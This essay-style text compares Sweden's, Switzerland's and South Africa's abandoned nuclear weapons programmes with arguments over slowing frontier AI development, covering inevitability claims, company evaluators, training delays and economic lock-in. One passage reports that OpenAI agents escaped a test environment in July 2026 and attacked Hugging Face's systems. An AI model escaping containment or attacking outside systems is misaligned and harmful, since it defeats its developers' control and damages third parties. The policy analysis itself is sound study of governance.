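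In 1957, 40 per cent of Swedes supported a Swedish bomb, 36 per cent opposed it and 24 per cent were unsure. By 1965 only 17 per cent supported it, 69 per cent opposed it and 14 per cent were unsure. Opposition rose by 33 points while the undecided share fell by only ten, so many people must have changed their minds. Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 19 August 1968 as a state without nuclear weapons.

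### Democracy, cost and American protection

Domestic opposition is the best explanation for the delay. In the mid-1950s Erlander, the prime minister, favoured the bomb, the Conservatives were pressing for it and the scientists were nearly ready. He held back because the issue might have split his party. The United States adopted a firm policy against a Swedish bomb by 1960, but only after parliament had postponed the decision. Erlander began to have doubts in 1957, and in 1961 he told his foreign minister, Östen Undén, that nuclear weapons would make Sweden more vulnerable.

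Cost and American policy better explain why the bomb's supporters gave up. The army and navy feared that the air force would get most of the nuclear money, while the air force feared losing its new fighter aircraft. At the end of the 1950s the United States lowered the price of enriched uranium, which buyers had to promise not to use for weapons. Heavy-water reactors then looked too expensive for electricity alone, and Sweden switched to light water. Electricity customers would no longer help pay for the reactors a bomb programme needed. Sweden built a second heavy-water reactor, at Marviken, but never put it into operation.

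The role of American protection is harder to measure. Under a 1960 policy document, the United States was to be prepared to help Sweden as part of a NATO or United Nations response if the Soviet bloc attacked Sweden alone. Jonter finds no evidence that Washington ever told the Swedish government about this policy. But Swedish commanders noticed a change in American attitudes and concluded that American nuclear weapons now protected their country. Cole (1994), in *Sweden Without the Bomb*, calls this "a most astonishing logic", and it was a bold assumption for a country outside NATO. Still, the belief made it easier for officers and Conservatives to give up the bomb. Some of the 69 per cent who opposed the bomb in 1965 may also have counted on American help, though opposition on that scale might have been enough to rule it out even without that expectation.

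The postponement gave these pressures time to take effect. Waiting cost little because Sweden had no arsenal to maintain, and it meant Erlander didn't have to defeat either side. Disarmament diplomacy then gave both sides something to support. The sociologist and diplomat Alva Myrdal developed Sweden's disarmament programme from 1961 and later shared the Nobel Peace Prize for her work. Brodén, Jonter and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear arms control, non-proliferation and disarmament in the Nordic region*, describe this diplomacy as "an exit" from the weapons plans.

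Swedes never voted directly on the bomb, and their government was not fully open about FOA's research. But they argued about it for more than a decade while Sweden had no bomb, whereas the British and French governments committed themselves to building one before most citizens knew. Sweden's decision therefore came closer to a democratic choice than Britain's or France's, although foreign policy and budgets also influenced it.

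Sweden now officially has the protection its officers once assumed. It joined NATO in 2024, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and accepted the alliance's policy of nuclear deterrence.

### Switzerland's two votes

Switzerland's plans also began in secret. In 1946 the defence minister, Karl Kobelt, asked parliament to fund nuclear research and said that no nuclear weapons were planned. *Historical Outline on the Question of Swiss Nuclear Armament* (Stussi-Lauterburg, 1996), an official history, calls his statement "a rather liberal interpretation" of the secret instructions to the government's scientists. By the mid-1950s many officers wanted the bomb. In November 1957 the air force commander, Etienne Primault, told a defence meeting that an aircraft like the French Mirage could carry atomic bombs to Moscow (Swiss National Museum, *Plans for a Swiss atomic bomb*, 2019).

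In July 1958 the Federal Council, the Swiss cabinet, declared that the army must have the most effective weapons, including nuclear weapons, to protect the country's independence and neutrality. Peace activists had founded a movement against nuclear armament that May, and they now collected signatures for a constitutional ban. The Social Democrats, who were as divided as their Swedish counterparts, proposed instead that the government must win a popular vote before acquiring nuclear weapons.

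Swiss voters rejected the ban on 1 April 1962, with 34.8 per cent in favour on a turnout of 55.6 per cent (Bolliger 2010, *Die Mehrheit in der Deutschschweiz verhindert ein Atomwaffenverbot*). Neuchâtel, Vaud, Geneva and Ticino voted yes, but every German-speaking canton voted no. Supporters of the ban said that defending Switzerland with nuclear weapons would be collective suicide and would make the country a target. Opponents called a ban premature because they expected small, "clean" bombs to become available soon.

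On 26 May 1963 the Swiss voted on the Social Democrats' proposal. It won 37.8 per cent of the vote on a turnout of 48.8 per cent. Bolliger (2010), in *Das Volk überlässt den Entscheid über die atomare Bewaffnung dem Parlament*, summarises the arguments. The Social Democrats said that letting citizens decide minor questions but not nuclear armament betrayed democracy, and that politicians too often followed the generals uncritically. Their opponents said that the people could not decide quickly enough on military matters, and that informing them fully would give away secrets.

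The Federal Council had made the argument about secrecy more precisely in November 1962. It said citizens might vote wrongly out of ignorance if it kept the necessary secrets, but if it revealed them, foreign suppliers might refuse to deliver the weapons or an enemy might learn how they worked. It argued that parliament's committees and experienced officials could study the facts in confidence instead.

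That argument soon looked weak. In 1961 the government had asked parliament for 871 million francs to buy 100 Mirage fighters, the aircraft that Primault had praised. In April 1964 it asked for another 576 million, two-thirds more. A parliamentary inquiry concluded that officials had misled parliament, and parliament cut the order to 57 aircraft. Since confidential scrutiny had failed on the price of a fighter, there was little reason to trust it on the much larger question of the bomb.

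Planning continued after both votes. In November 1963 a senior planner estimated that a uranium bomb programme would cost 720 million francs over 35 years, and a plutonium programme 2,100 million over 27 years. In the spring of 1964 planners studied the possibility of underground tests on Swiss soil. They wanted 50 bombs of 60 to 100 kilotons each, at least four times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. SwissCommunity's *Ban nuclear weapons* adds that they hoped for another 200 later.

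Switzerland never built a bomb. The Federal Council repeatedly refused to let officers ask other countries for nuclear weapons. In 1960, for example, it turned down a request to seek offers from the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. After the Mirage affair, it limited the military's nuclear work to a single expert. Switzerland signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and ratified it in 1977, but did not officially close its secret programme until 1988.

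Egeland, Fraise and Taha (2021), in *Casting the atomic canon*, write that in both Sweden and Switzerland the bomb's moral, political and security drawbacks came to outweigh its military value and prestige. This explanation fits Sweden better than Switzerland, where ministers seem to have avoided the decision for years while the drawbacks of approving a bomb grew and no acceptable supplier appeared.

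The two results do not show that the public approved of a Swiss bomb, because voters who rejected a ban did not necessarily want the weapon. Many may have wanted to keep the option open or to leave the matter to the government. The votes left the authorities free to act, and they took no action. A yes in 1962 would have settled much more, because a constitutional ban would have bound every later government until the people voted to remove it. Neither vote decided the outcome, but the first gave citizens a real choice that the British and French never had. The second is more troubling, since a majority of those voting gave up the right to make that choice again.

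The Swiss may return to the subject of nuclear weapons in a popular vote on joining the 2017 treaty that bans them. Campaigners have been collecting signatures for the vote, although the Federal Council again decided in 2024 not to join, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW)*.

### South Africa's six bombs

South Africa went further than Sweden or Switzerland. In the 1970s and 1980s its apartheid government secretly enriched uranium and built six bombs of the simplest type, in which a gun fires one piece of uranium into another. It planned to reveal the bombs to Western governments in an emergency to frighten them into helping. The black majority could not vote, and even the white minority did not know it was paying for the bombs.

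F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989 and soon ordered the bombs destroyed. Technicians took them apart, melted down the uranium and destroyed most of the technical documents. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, but de Klerk didn't tell parliament about the arsenal until March 1993, after the last bomb had been dismantled.

F. W. de Klerk said the bombs had lost their purpose because the Cold War was over, Cuban troops were leaving Angola and neighbouring Namibia was becoming independent. He also said giving them up would help end South Africa's isolation. Many observers suspect that he did not want a black-led government to inherit them. These motives are compatible, and all of them made disarmament attractive to the few people who knew about the arsenal.

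Secrecy probably made the reversal easier. No town could campaign for its bomb factory, and no party had to defend its earlier support for the weapons. It also helped that no ally relied on the bombs for protection. South Africa shows that a government can dismantle finished nuclear weapons, but the public had no say until afterwards. Since 1994, governments elected by universal suffrage have kept the country free of nuclear weapons, and South Africa ratified the ban treaty in 2019.

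### What people forget when they stop making bombs

A common objection to abolition is that nobody can uninvent nuclear weapons. An opinion article in Common Dreams replies that people seldom uninvent technologies but abandon them all the time. People stopped using the penny-farthing bicycle and the hand mortar, a seventeenth-century grenade gun that often endangered its owner, although nobody forgot how to make them. These examples show that an invention need not stay in use just because someone remembers it. But armies gave up most old weapons for better ones, and an army without hand mortars had nothing to fear from an enemy that kept them. The article also assumes that nuclear weapons are useless, which their defenders deny.

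In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi offered a more ambitious reply, arguing that making bombs depends on tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by practice and cannot fully write down. If a generation passed without anyone designing or testing a bomb, much of that skill would die with the people who had it. Later builders would have to reinvent the weapon, even if they could still find the physics in libraries.

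Part of their evidence came from interviews with American weapon designers, who described their work as a matter of judgement. Computer programs could not simulate every detail of an explosion, so designers had to know from experience when to trust the results. Later nuclear programmes also fit the argument, since they should have been much faster than the first if written instructions were enough. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, and still needed four years after the war to test a copy. Britain took nearly six years from Attlee's decision to its first test, although British scientists had worked on the American bomb.

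Those delays are weaker evidence than they seem, because producing plutonium takes reactors and factories as well as skill, and both countries were recovering from a war. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory tried to test the skill separately by asking a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources. Within about three years they had a design that experts thought would work. They did not have to build it, so the experiment did not test the skills of machinists and chemists.

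### Unmaking a weapons complex

Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, uses "unmaking" nuclear weapons to mean more than forgetting. He treats a nuclear weapons complex as a large technical system of the kind Hughes studied, held together by materials, skills, institutions and shared ideas about what the weapons are for. A government has to keep renewing these by training recruits, repairing factories and persuading legislators to pay. If it stops, the links between them weaken. At first the parts lie idle and people can reconnect them fairly easily, which he calls weak decline. In strong decline the parts themselves are gone, because the factories have closed and the experts have retired or died.

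No large nuclear power has disarmed, so Ritchie looks at what happened in the United States after the Cold War. Senior officials lost interest in nuclear weapons, and officers saw fewer career prospects in them. Safety and environmental problems closed the Rocky Flats plant, which left the government little choice but to stop making a warhead for its submarine missiles. Officials estimated that moving the plant's work elsewhere would take at least 12 years. Critics complained of "structural disarmament", although nobody had decided to disarm.

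Nuclear testing is his most striking example. The United States stopped explosive tests in 1992, but from 1993 the president required officials to be able to resume them within two to three years. The test site held exercises and kept a list of retired specialists. But a 2021 Johns Hopkins University study found that the government would struggle to meet the deadline, because the teams had dispersed and much of the equipment was no longer in use. John Hopkins, a retired Los Alamos official, wrote that the whole process would have to be "reinvented, not simply resumed".

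That may overstate the loss. In 2017 the Department of Energy said it could carry out a simple test within six to ten months if it had waivers from the usual rules, and people who warn about lost skills are often arguing for more money for the laboratories. The United States also stopped much of the decline by spending heavily on computers and experimental facilities for checking old warheads without exploding them. A government that is worried about losing these skills can therefore pay to keep them.

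Ritchie accepts that a determined state could probably rebuild its weapons after disarming, and that a simple fission bomb for delivery by aircraft would be much easier to recreate than a small thermonuclear warhead for a missile. A civilian nuclear industry would preserve some of the skills and materials. South Africa, for example, kept the uranium from its bombs, which was the hardest part to make and is now under international inspection.

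Rebuilding would also be faster than inventing the bomb, because scientists would have decades of published physics and would already know that the bomb works, which those of 1943 did not. Better computers have made design easier, and an AI system that could read old test records, run simulations and spot doubtful results might supply some of the judgement that designers once gained through years of practice. Outsiders cannot easily find out how far this use of AI has gone, since the work would be secret. But software cannot provide enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either takes large facilities that inspectors have a chance of finding. Anyone who wants disarmament to last should therefore rely more on controlling these materials than on the loss of expertise.

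### "Can be rebuilt" and "must be kept"

Even if every state could rebuild its weapons, that would not mean any state must keep them. In October 2025, amid rumours that Sweden might revive its old programme, its defence chief, General Michael Claesson, said there was no plan to restart it "right now" (Allen, 2025, *Sweden's Top General Sets Record Straight on Rumors Over Nuclear Weapons Program*). Sweden could probably build a bomb within some years if it wanted to.

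The argument that nuclear weapons must be kept because they can be rebuilt also assumes that a rival could rebuild first and exploit its lead. Schelling feared that this could happen in a disarmed world. If two disarmed states each needed 12 months to make a bomb, one might start in secret and be discovered by inspectors after three months. Even if the other started immediately, the first would have a monopoly for three months, the time the inspectors took to detect its work.

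Suppose instead that both states have lost so much skill that they would need five years to rebuild. The monopoly would still last three months, but other governments would have four years and nine months, rather than nine months, to stop the cheat by sanctions or force. The loss of skill helps most when it is roughly equal. If the cheat needed six months and its rival two years, the monopoly would last 21 months. A state with a large civilian nuclear industry or much better AI might have such an advantage, so a disarmament treaty would have to address unequal ability to rebuild as well as warheads.

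A hidden arsenal would be more dangerous than a secret attempt to rebuild, because a state that had kept ten bombs would have a nuclear monopoly from the first day. This danger is a better argument for keeping nuclear weapons than the claim that nobody can uninvent them. International inspectors spent about two years checking South Africa's uranium records, though its plant had made enough for only about seven bombs. The American and Soviet plants ran for decades and made enough for tens of thousands.

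## Frontier AI: the argument that it cannot be stopped

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the leading American AI companies. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". In September he urged the whole industry to slow down, and on 30 November he announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model. He still thinks that stopping is infeasible, but he now treats slowing down as a choice that companies can make.

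His January essay contains most of an argument that is common in the industry:

1. Companies know how to build very powerful AI.
2. If one company or country holds back, its rivals will build it anyway.
3. Nobody can check that rivals are holding back, or force them to.
4. So there is nothing to decide.

Evidence can count for or against the claims about know-how, rivals and checking. Even if they were all true, the conclusion that there is "nothing to decide" might not follow.

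### Know-how

Amodei wrote in January that the formula for powerful AI is so simple that it almost emerges by itself from enough data and computing power. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he also says that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That closeness supports his claim, since it would be unlikely if success depended on a secret that one company could keep.

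Knowing the algorithms isn't enough to build a frontier model, however. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, quotes Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, who told a Senate hearing in 2023 that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle" because the algorithms are public and anyone can send software across the world at the press of a button. But frontier models also need data centres with huge numbers of the kind of chip Nvidia designs, and nobody can send a data centre that way. Dally was right that nobody can recall a model once it is public, but it is easier to prevent a new one from being trained, because few companies could train it.

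### Rivals

The argument "If we don't, they will" assumes that rivals move at the same speed whatever the leader does. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* tests this assumption. It estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow the American companies' work. They can train on the output of American models, copy methods that Americans have already proved, and sometimes steal secrets.

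If American companies waited longer to release new models, Chinese companies would have less to learn from, and the American lead might hold or even grow. If American companies instead limited their computing power or their use of AI to do AI research, ChinaTalk expects them to lose some, but probably not all, of their lead. Each step up in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last, and China is short of chips.

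These estimates come from one analyst and concern slowing down rather than stopping. If the Americans stopped, Chinese companies would presumably catch up eventually, even with no one ahead to follow. Rivalry therefore limits how long one country can hold back alone, but the leading country can show some restraint without losing its lead.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that this isn't enough. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. The United States would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race,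 and then as slowly as it could without losing. A joint slowdown depends on China's agreement, and it is hard to know whether China would agree before anyone has made it a serious offer. In September 2026 the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but a hotline would not limit development.

### Checking

In January Amodei saw no meaningful way to enforce a slowdown on authoritarian countries. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) had proposed a way to check at least the AI companies. Outside evaluators would work permanently inside each company with the same access as employees, much as supervisors do in some banks. Anthropic promised to let them in without waiting for its competitors. According to SMARTmania's *Šéf Anthropicu varuje*, the evaluators would have their own passes and laptops and could publish their findings without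 company censorship.

The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants doubted in 1946 that able scientists would take a job inspecting uranium plants, but AI companies have found willing inspectors. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. An outside body can therefore measure the pace of development, and any agreement to slow down would require such measurement.

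Access has been less complete than the companies promised. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the companies are not giving evaluators everything an employee would see, partly to protect their intellectual property. Anthropic's delay is hard to verify. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the critic's newsletter Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the day training begins. Its author still believes that Anthropic moved something, because the company had already told investors in its October share prospectus about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk.

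All this concerns companies that agreed to give outsiders access. It is little help in judging whether American inspectors could ever check a Chinese laboratory, or the reverse, and the case for inevitability is strongest on that question. Enforcement within one country is a more familiar problem, because a government can pass a law and punish companies that break it.

### Is there really nothing to decide?

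Even if no government can stop AI worldwide, each can still decide how fast its own companies develop it and which safeguards they need. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the risks of AI "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build ..." and by the societies that govern it. He also calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable".

Arguing that a pause is infeasible is different from arguing that it is undesirable. Mowshowitz would like Amodei to say whether he would want a pause that included every relevant party. If he would, the obstacle is the rivals, and diplomacy might remove it. If not, he opposes a pause even if it is feasible. Amodei's other reasons are that AI will bring great benefits and that he believes companies can build it safely. Unlike the claim that nobody can stop AI, which leaves voters nothing to decide, these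 are good reasons to offer voters, who can weigh them and disagree.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) borrows a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland's book on war and technology, in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. The metaphor works less well for rival countries, because a country that rejects a technology is still affected by its neighbour's use of it. Jedlička also describes how a belief can make itself true. If depositors think a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Something similar could happen among AI companies, because a company that expects its rivals never to slow down has a reason to hurry, which gives its rivals a reason to hurry too.

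Some people in the industry seem to feel trapped by this. Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* quotes the writer Ruxandra Teslo, who told a *New York Times* reporter about a feeling of inevitability and helplessness among those who create AI. She said some of them want an external force to stop them because they feel they can't stop on their own. This is one observer's impression, but people who hope to be stopped see AI as a case of lock-in that a government could end, not as a fact of nature.

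### What senators thought they could do

Rachel Leach studied how US senators talked about AI when they first considered laws on it. She analyzed six hearings on AI oversight that a Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. She coded passages of one to six lines by theme and found three ideas that industry witnesses often voiced and senators took up: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies building it serve the nation's values and interests.

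Leach says that industry witnesses "frequently" suggested AI was unavoidable but gives no count, so her study doesn't show what share of them did so, or how many senators agreed. The size of the industry's presence is also uncertain, because she puts it at ten of sixteen participants but gives a total of 21 witnesses.

Leach's examples vary in strength. Dally was explicit, and Senator Cory Booker used the same image, saying there was "no way to put this genie in the bottle". Leach presents this as senators adopting the industry's ideas, but Booker can't have got the image from Dally, because he spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, never called AI inevitable. Leach infers that he assumed it because he talked only about when and how his company should release its systems.

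Her most important example is the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal. He knew that some experts wanted a pause, and two of them, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, testified before him. Both had signed a 2023 open letter asking companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. "I don't think it's going to happen," Blumenthal said, and he compared the industry to a gold rush with no rules and few law enforcers. The comparison is odd because Blumenthal, as a senator, can help write the missing rules.

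Leach goes too far in concluding that neither Altman nor Blumenthal would consider regulation to slow AI or limit the companies' power. Altman told the first hearing that a government agency should license the most capable models, and in September 2023 Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed their own licensing system. An agency that can refuse a licence can limit a company's power. Blumenthal did rule out a general pause. His position resembles that of governments that bargain over the size of a nuclear arsenal but treat its existence as settled.

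Rivalry with China also affected what kind of law seemed acceptable. Rijul Gupta, who runs the company Deep Media, warned senators against adopting China's state-driven approach to regulation and contrasted it with America's market-driven one. Leach finds it contradictory that the industry presents AI as unstoppable, yet so fragile that anything beyond light regulation would hold it back. The two claims can be reconciled if AI in general is unstoppable but America's lead is fragile. Regulation could then at least change which country leads, so a senator who believes this would still have a great deal to decide.

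### Slowing down in 2026

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused the training of its largest planned model. Amodei gave the incident as one of two reasons for his September essay. The other was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, which could make progress too fast for anyone to understand or control. Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* reports that Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed with him within hours or days.

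On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would begin pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model in January instead of November. The company wanted time to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. It will delay further if it isn't satisfied by January. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on more capable ones. Amodei wants the law to require all frontier companies to wait 60 to 90 days.

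On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to keep building smarter AI but limit how far it can surpass people, and they propose shared standards as a starting point. They also write that society has to decide how far AI should surpass people.

So far the practical effect is small. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimate that Anthropic's training delay will put off dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The delay affects one company, whose smaller-scale research continues. The waiting period could achieve more because it recurs with every new model. Gould and Bostock (2026) use the same group's model of AI progress in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They calculate that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence, AI far more capable than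 any human, by 37 days, and a 60-day wait would postpone it by 126 days. These delays are limited because researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two", but 126 days is only about a third of a year. The estimates come from a model of something that has never happened, so they are not as precise as they look. Still, on these estimates even the proposed law would slow the industry very little, which is relevant to anyone who thinks the industry has already slowed down.

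Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent that day despite the delay, though Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy them at the close. If slowing down slightly does a company so little harm, competition may be a weaker reason for not slowing down than executives have claimed. A delay long enough to matter would be a much harder test of this.

### Whose choice it is

These decisions disprove the claim that there is nothing to decide, but they aren't democratic. Anthropic decided when to pause and will decide when it has done enough, and voters can't stop its directors from changing course. When F. W. de Klerk dismantled South Africa's bombs, a few people also made the decision without giving the public a say.

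Amodei wants the authorities to be able to block both the training and the release of models that pose unacceptable risks, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). In his September essay, he says that society "must have a say" and that a slower pace would leave time for public deliberation.

In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80 per cent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant slower development. The question combined two kinds of rule and didn't mention China, and support for a full pause could be much lower. After the November 2026 midterm elections, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reported the view that voters had shown they were "unhappy about AI", but people can be unhappy about jobs or electricity bills without wanting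 research to slow down.

A bill before Congress is more drastic than anything the companies propose. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September. It would ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced models until a new federal regulator exists. Companies that evaded the ban could be dissolved, and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. The bill may well fail, but legislators who vote on it will have to take a position on whether development should continue. Federal legislation has largely stalled under the Republicans, and Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027.

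On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to the Associated Press. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower development. Competition law exists partly to stop companies from jointly holding back a product at their customers' expense, and a coordinated slowdown would look much like that, whatever its purpose. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for talks about safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

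Whether or not the subscribers have a good case, they have identified a problem with letting AI companies decide how fast AI develops. A few executives who agree to delay a technology for everyone exercise a power that nobody gave them, even if they use it well. A law requiring every company to wait would avoid the charge of collusion, and voters could later elect people to repeal it.

### A danger that ends, or one that lasts

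How long such a law would have to last depends on the kind of danger. Philosophers who study catastrophes, including Nick Bostrom, distinguish state risks from transition risks. A state risk lasts as long as the world remains in a certain condition. For example, the risk of nuclear war lasts as long as countries have nuclear weapons. A transition risk comes from a change and ends once people have got through the change safely.

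The difference affects what a delay can achieve. If the danger of AI lies in one transition, slowing down helps only if researchers use the time to make that transition safer, and the restrictions can end once they have solved the problem. If AI instead carries a steady yearly risk of catastrophe, each year of delay avoids a year of risk, but the risk has no end date.

Amodei usually writes as if AI were a transition risk. He calls the present a "technological adolescence" and a rite of passage, which implies a stage that will end. Lifland's plan for a long slowdown similarly treats the risk as temporary, since its purpose is to allow time to learn how to align superintelligence with high confidence.

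*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in*, which used the bomb to explain why dangerous technologies persist, raises the possibility that AI is a state risk instead. The philosophers Simon Friederich and Leonard Dung give a reason to take this seriously when they criticise the habit of treating alignment as a technical problem that scientists could solve once and for all, as the Manhattan Project solved how to build a bomb. If they are right, developers may have to align every new model afresh, for new uses and under new commercial pressures, and each attempt could fail. The tragedy of the uncommons, the neglect of rare catastrophes, would then apply to AI too.

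Amodei's best reply is that well-made AI will be among the best defences against careless or malicious AI. If those defences keep improving, the yearly risk could fall fast enough to keep the total risk small, as it could for nuclear war. But the defences would have to stay ahead of attackers with every new generation of models, and somebody would have to keep checking that they did.

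## Frontier AI: data centres, money and dependence

Anthropic could delay training a model by six weeks and see its share price rise the same day. Giving up frontier AI, or even shrinking it, would be much harder, whether or not anyone believes that AI is inevitable. Companies have invested huge sums in data centres, customers have arranged their work around particular models, more than a billion people use AI, and armed forces fear falling behind. Some of these forms of lock-in would be much quicker to undo than others.

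### Chips, buildings and power

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta invested more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. They expect to invest $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year. Most of that goes to data centres and their chips, though some pays for other things, such as Amazon's warehouses. The four companies spend more in under two months than Britain plans to spend on its entire military nuclear programme in four years.

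As with Austria's finished reactor at Zwentendorf, stopping now would mean giving up equipment that its owners have already paid for. But chips age much faster than reactors, and companies usually write off their servers over about five or six years. Suppose a company spends $100 billion a year on chips that lose their value evenly over five years. Just after its fifth yearly purchase, its chips are worth $300 billion. If it then buys no more, they are worth $120 billion after two years and $60 billion after three. A halt with three years' notice would therefore destroy a fifth as much value as an immediate one, provided the company stopped buying chips once notice was given. This estimate excludes lost profits, which might be larger.

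Buildings, grid connections and power contracts last longer than chips. Microsoft's contract for electricity from Three Mile Island runs for 20 years. But other customers can use that electricity, so these assets would keep much of their value if AI shrank, whereas a warhead factory has few other uses. They would also make it easy to start again, since a company that still had a site and a power supply would mainly need new chips.

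One AI company has also promised to buy $250 billion of services from a single cloud provider (Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*). If that company had to shrink, the provider and its lenders would share the loss. Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after investment, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year (Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). A company in that position needs AI revenue to grow, so it has a strong reason to look for new uses and resist limits. Thomas Hughes saw the same thing at BASF, where expensive plants and idle engineers led the company to look for its next project.

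Planned spending is different because it is not yet a sunk cost. Microsoft cut its spending forecast for 2026 by $5 billion merely because suppliers delivered capacity late. The lock-in from chips lasts only as long as companies keep buying them, a decision they make every year.

### Work built around one provider

The computer scientist Francisco Herrera proposes that AI has become infrastructure when people organise their work around it, need access to it to take part, and can't replace it without serious disruption. His paper, *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026), is conceptual and does not measure these conditions. In June 2026, however, the US government unintentionally ran something like an experiment.

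On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreigners from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). They returned on 1 July. During those 19 days, customers could still use competing models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

An office that uses AI to draft letters could probably change provider in a day, but a company whose product depends on how one model behaves would have to retest everything, which might take weeks or months. Stanger adds that people who switch can't take with them the months of conversations and corrections that have made a system useful to them.

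Customers can therefore stop depending on one provider fairly quickly, as long as there is another to go to. But the easier it is to switch, the harder it is for a government to withdraw the technology itself, because customers move to another provider. Running AI at home also makes people less dependent on cloud companies and withdrawal harder for governments. Nvidia and Microsoft have announced a laptop chip that can run a model with 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and no government can remotely switch off a copy running on someone's laptop.

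Whole countries can depend on a provider too. The newsletter Eye on AI, in an issue reposted as MEXC's *Decision on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* (2026), described panic in Europe after Europeans lost the models because of Washington's June order. Herrera uses Spain and Chile as examples of countries that may adopt AI widely without controlling the money or computing power behind it. Their position resembles that of countries under an ally's nuclear protection, whose citizens can't vote out the president who decides. But a European company can replace an American model with a Chinese or European one much more easily than its government can replace an American nuclear guarantee.

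Lost skills would take longest to recover. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (Schieferdecker, 2026) describes how AI agents now plan, write, test and revise software, while engineers move towards setting goals and checking results. If companies stop training people to write software themselves, going back could take as long as it took Britain's submarine builders to recover from the gap in orders in the 1990s. Retiring bomb designers take tacit knowledge with them, which makes it harder for a country to return to nuclear weapons. The same loss among programmers makes it harder to give up AI.

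### A billion users

OpenAI alone reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. Any of them could stop tomorrow, and most would lose some convenience and a few habits. But a government that made them all stop would be taking away something people use for work, schooling and medical questions. Nuclear weapons have no users in this sense, so most people's working day would be the same if Britain scrapped its warheads.

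Increasing returns strengthen this form of lock-in, since companies can use what they learn from existing users to make the product more attractive to new ones. But people who use AI don't necessarily approve of it. In polling reported in CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, a majority of Americans expected AI to take away jobs, and nearly two-thirds thought government policy would probably not ensure its appropriate use. Someone can use a chatbot every day and still want the next model to come more slowly. A billion users are a strong obstacle to a ban, but a weak one to a delay, because a delay would take nothing away from them.

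### Military and intelligence use

Anthropic tried to insist on safeguards for how the armed forces used its models, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. The government responded by trying to label the company a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth boasted that he had thrown it out of the building forever. Presumably the Pentagon could do without Anthropic because other companies sell similar models. If so, one company's refusal restricts only the use of its own models, and armies can still use AI from other companies for the same purposes.

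Military reliance on AI in general would be much slower to undo because, as with nuclear weapons, rivals might not give it up too. Computer security has the same problem, since if defenders stop using AI to find flaws, attackers who still use it may find them instead. A government would not have to wait for a contract to expire, but it may have to persuade its rivals to stop as well, which has no set timetable.

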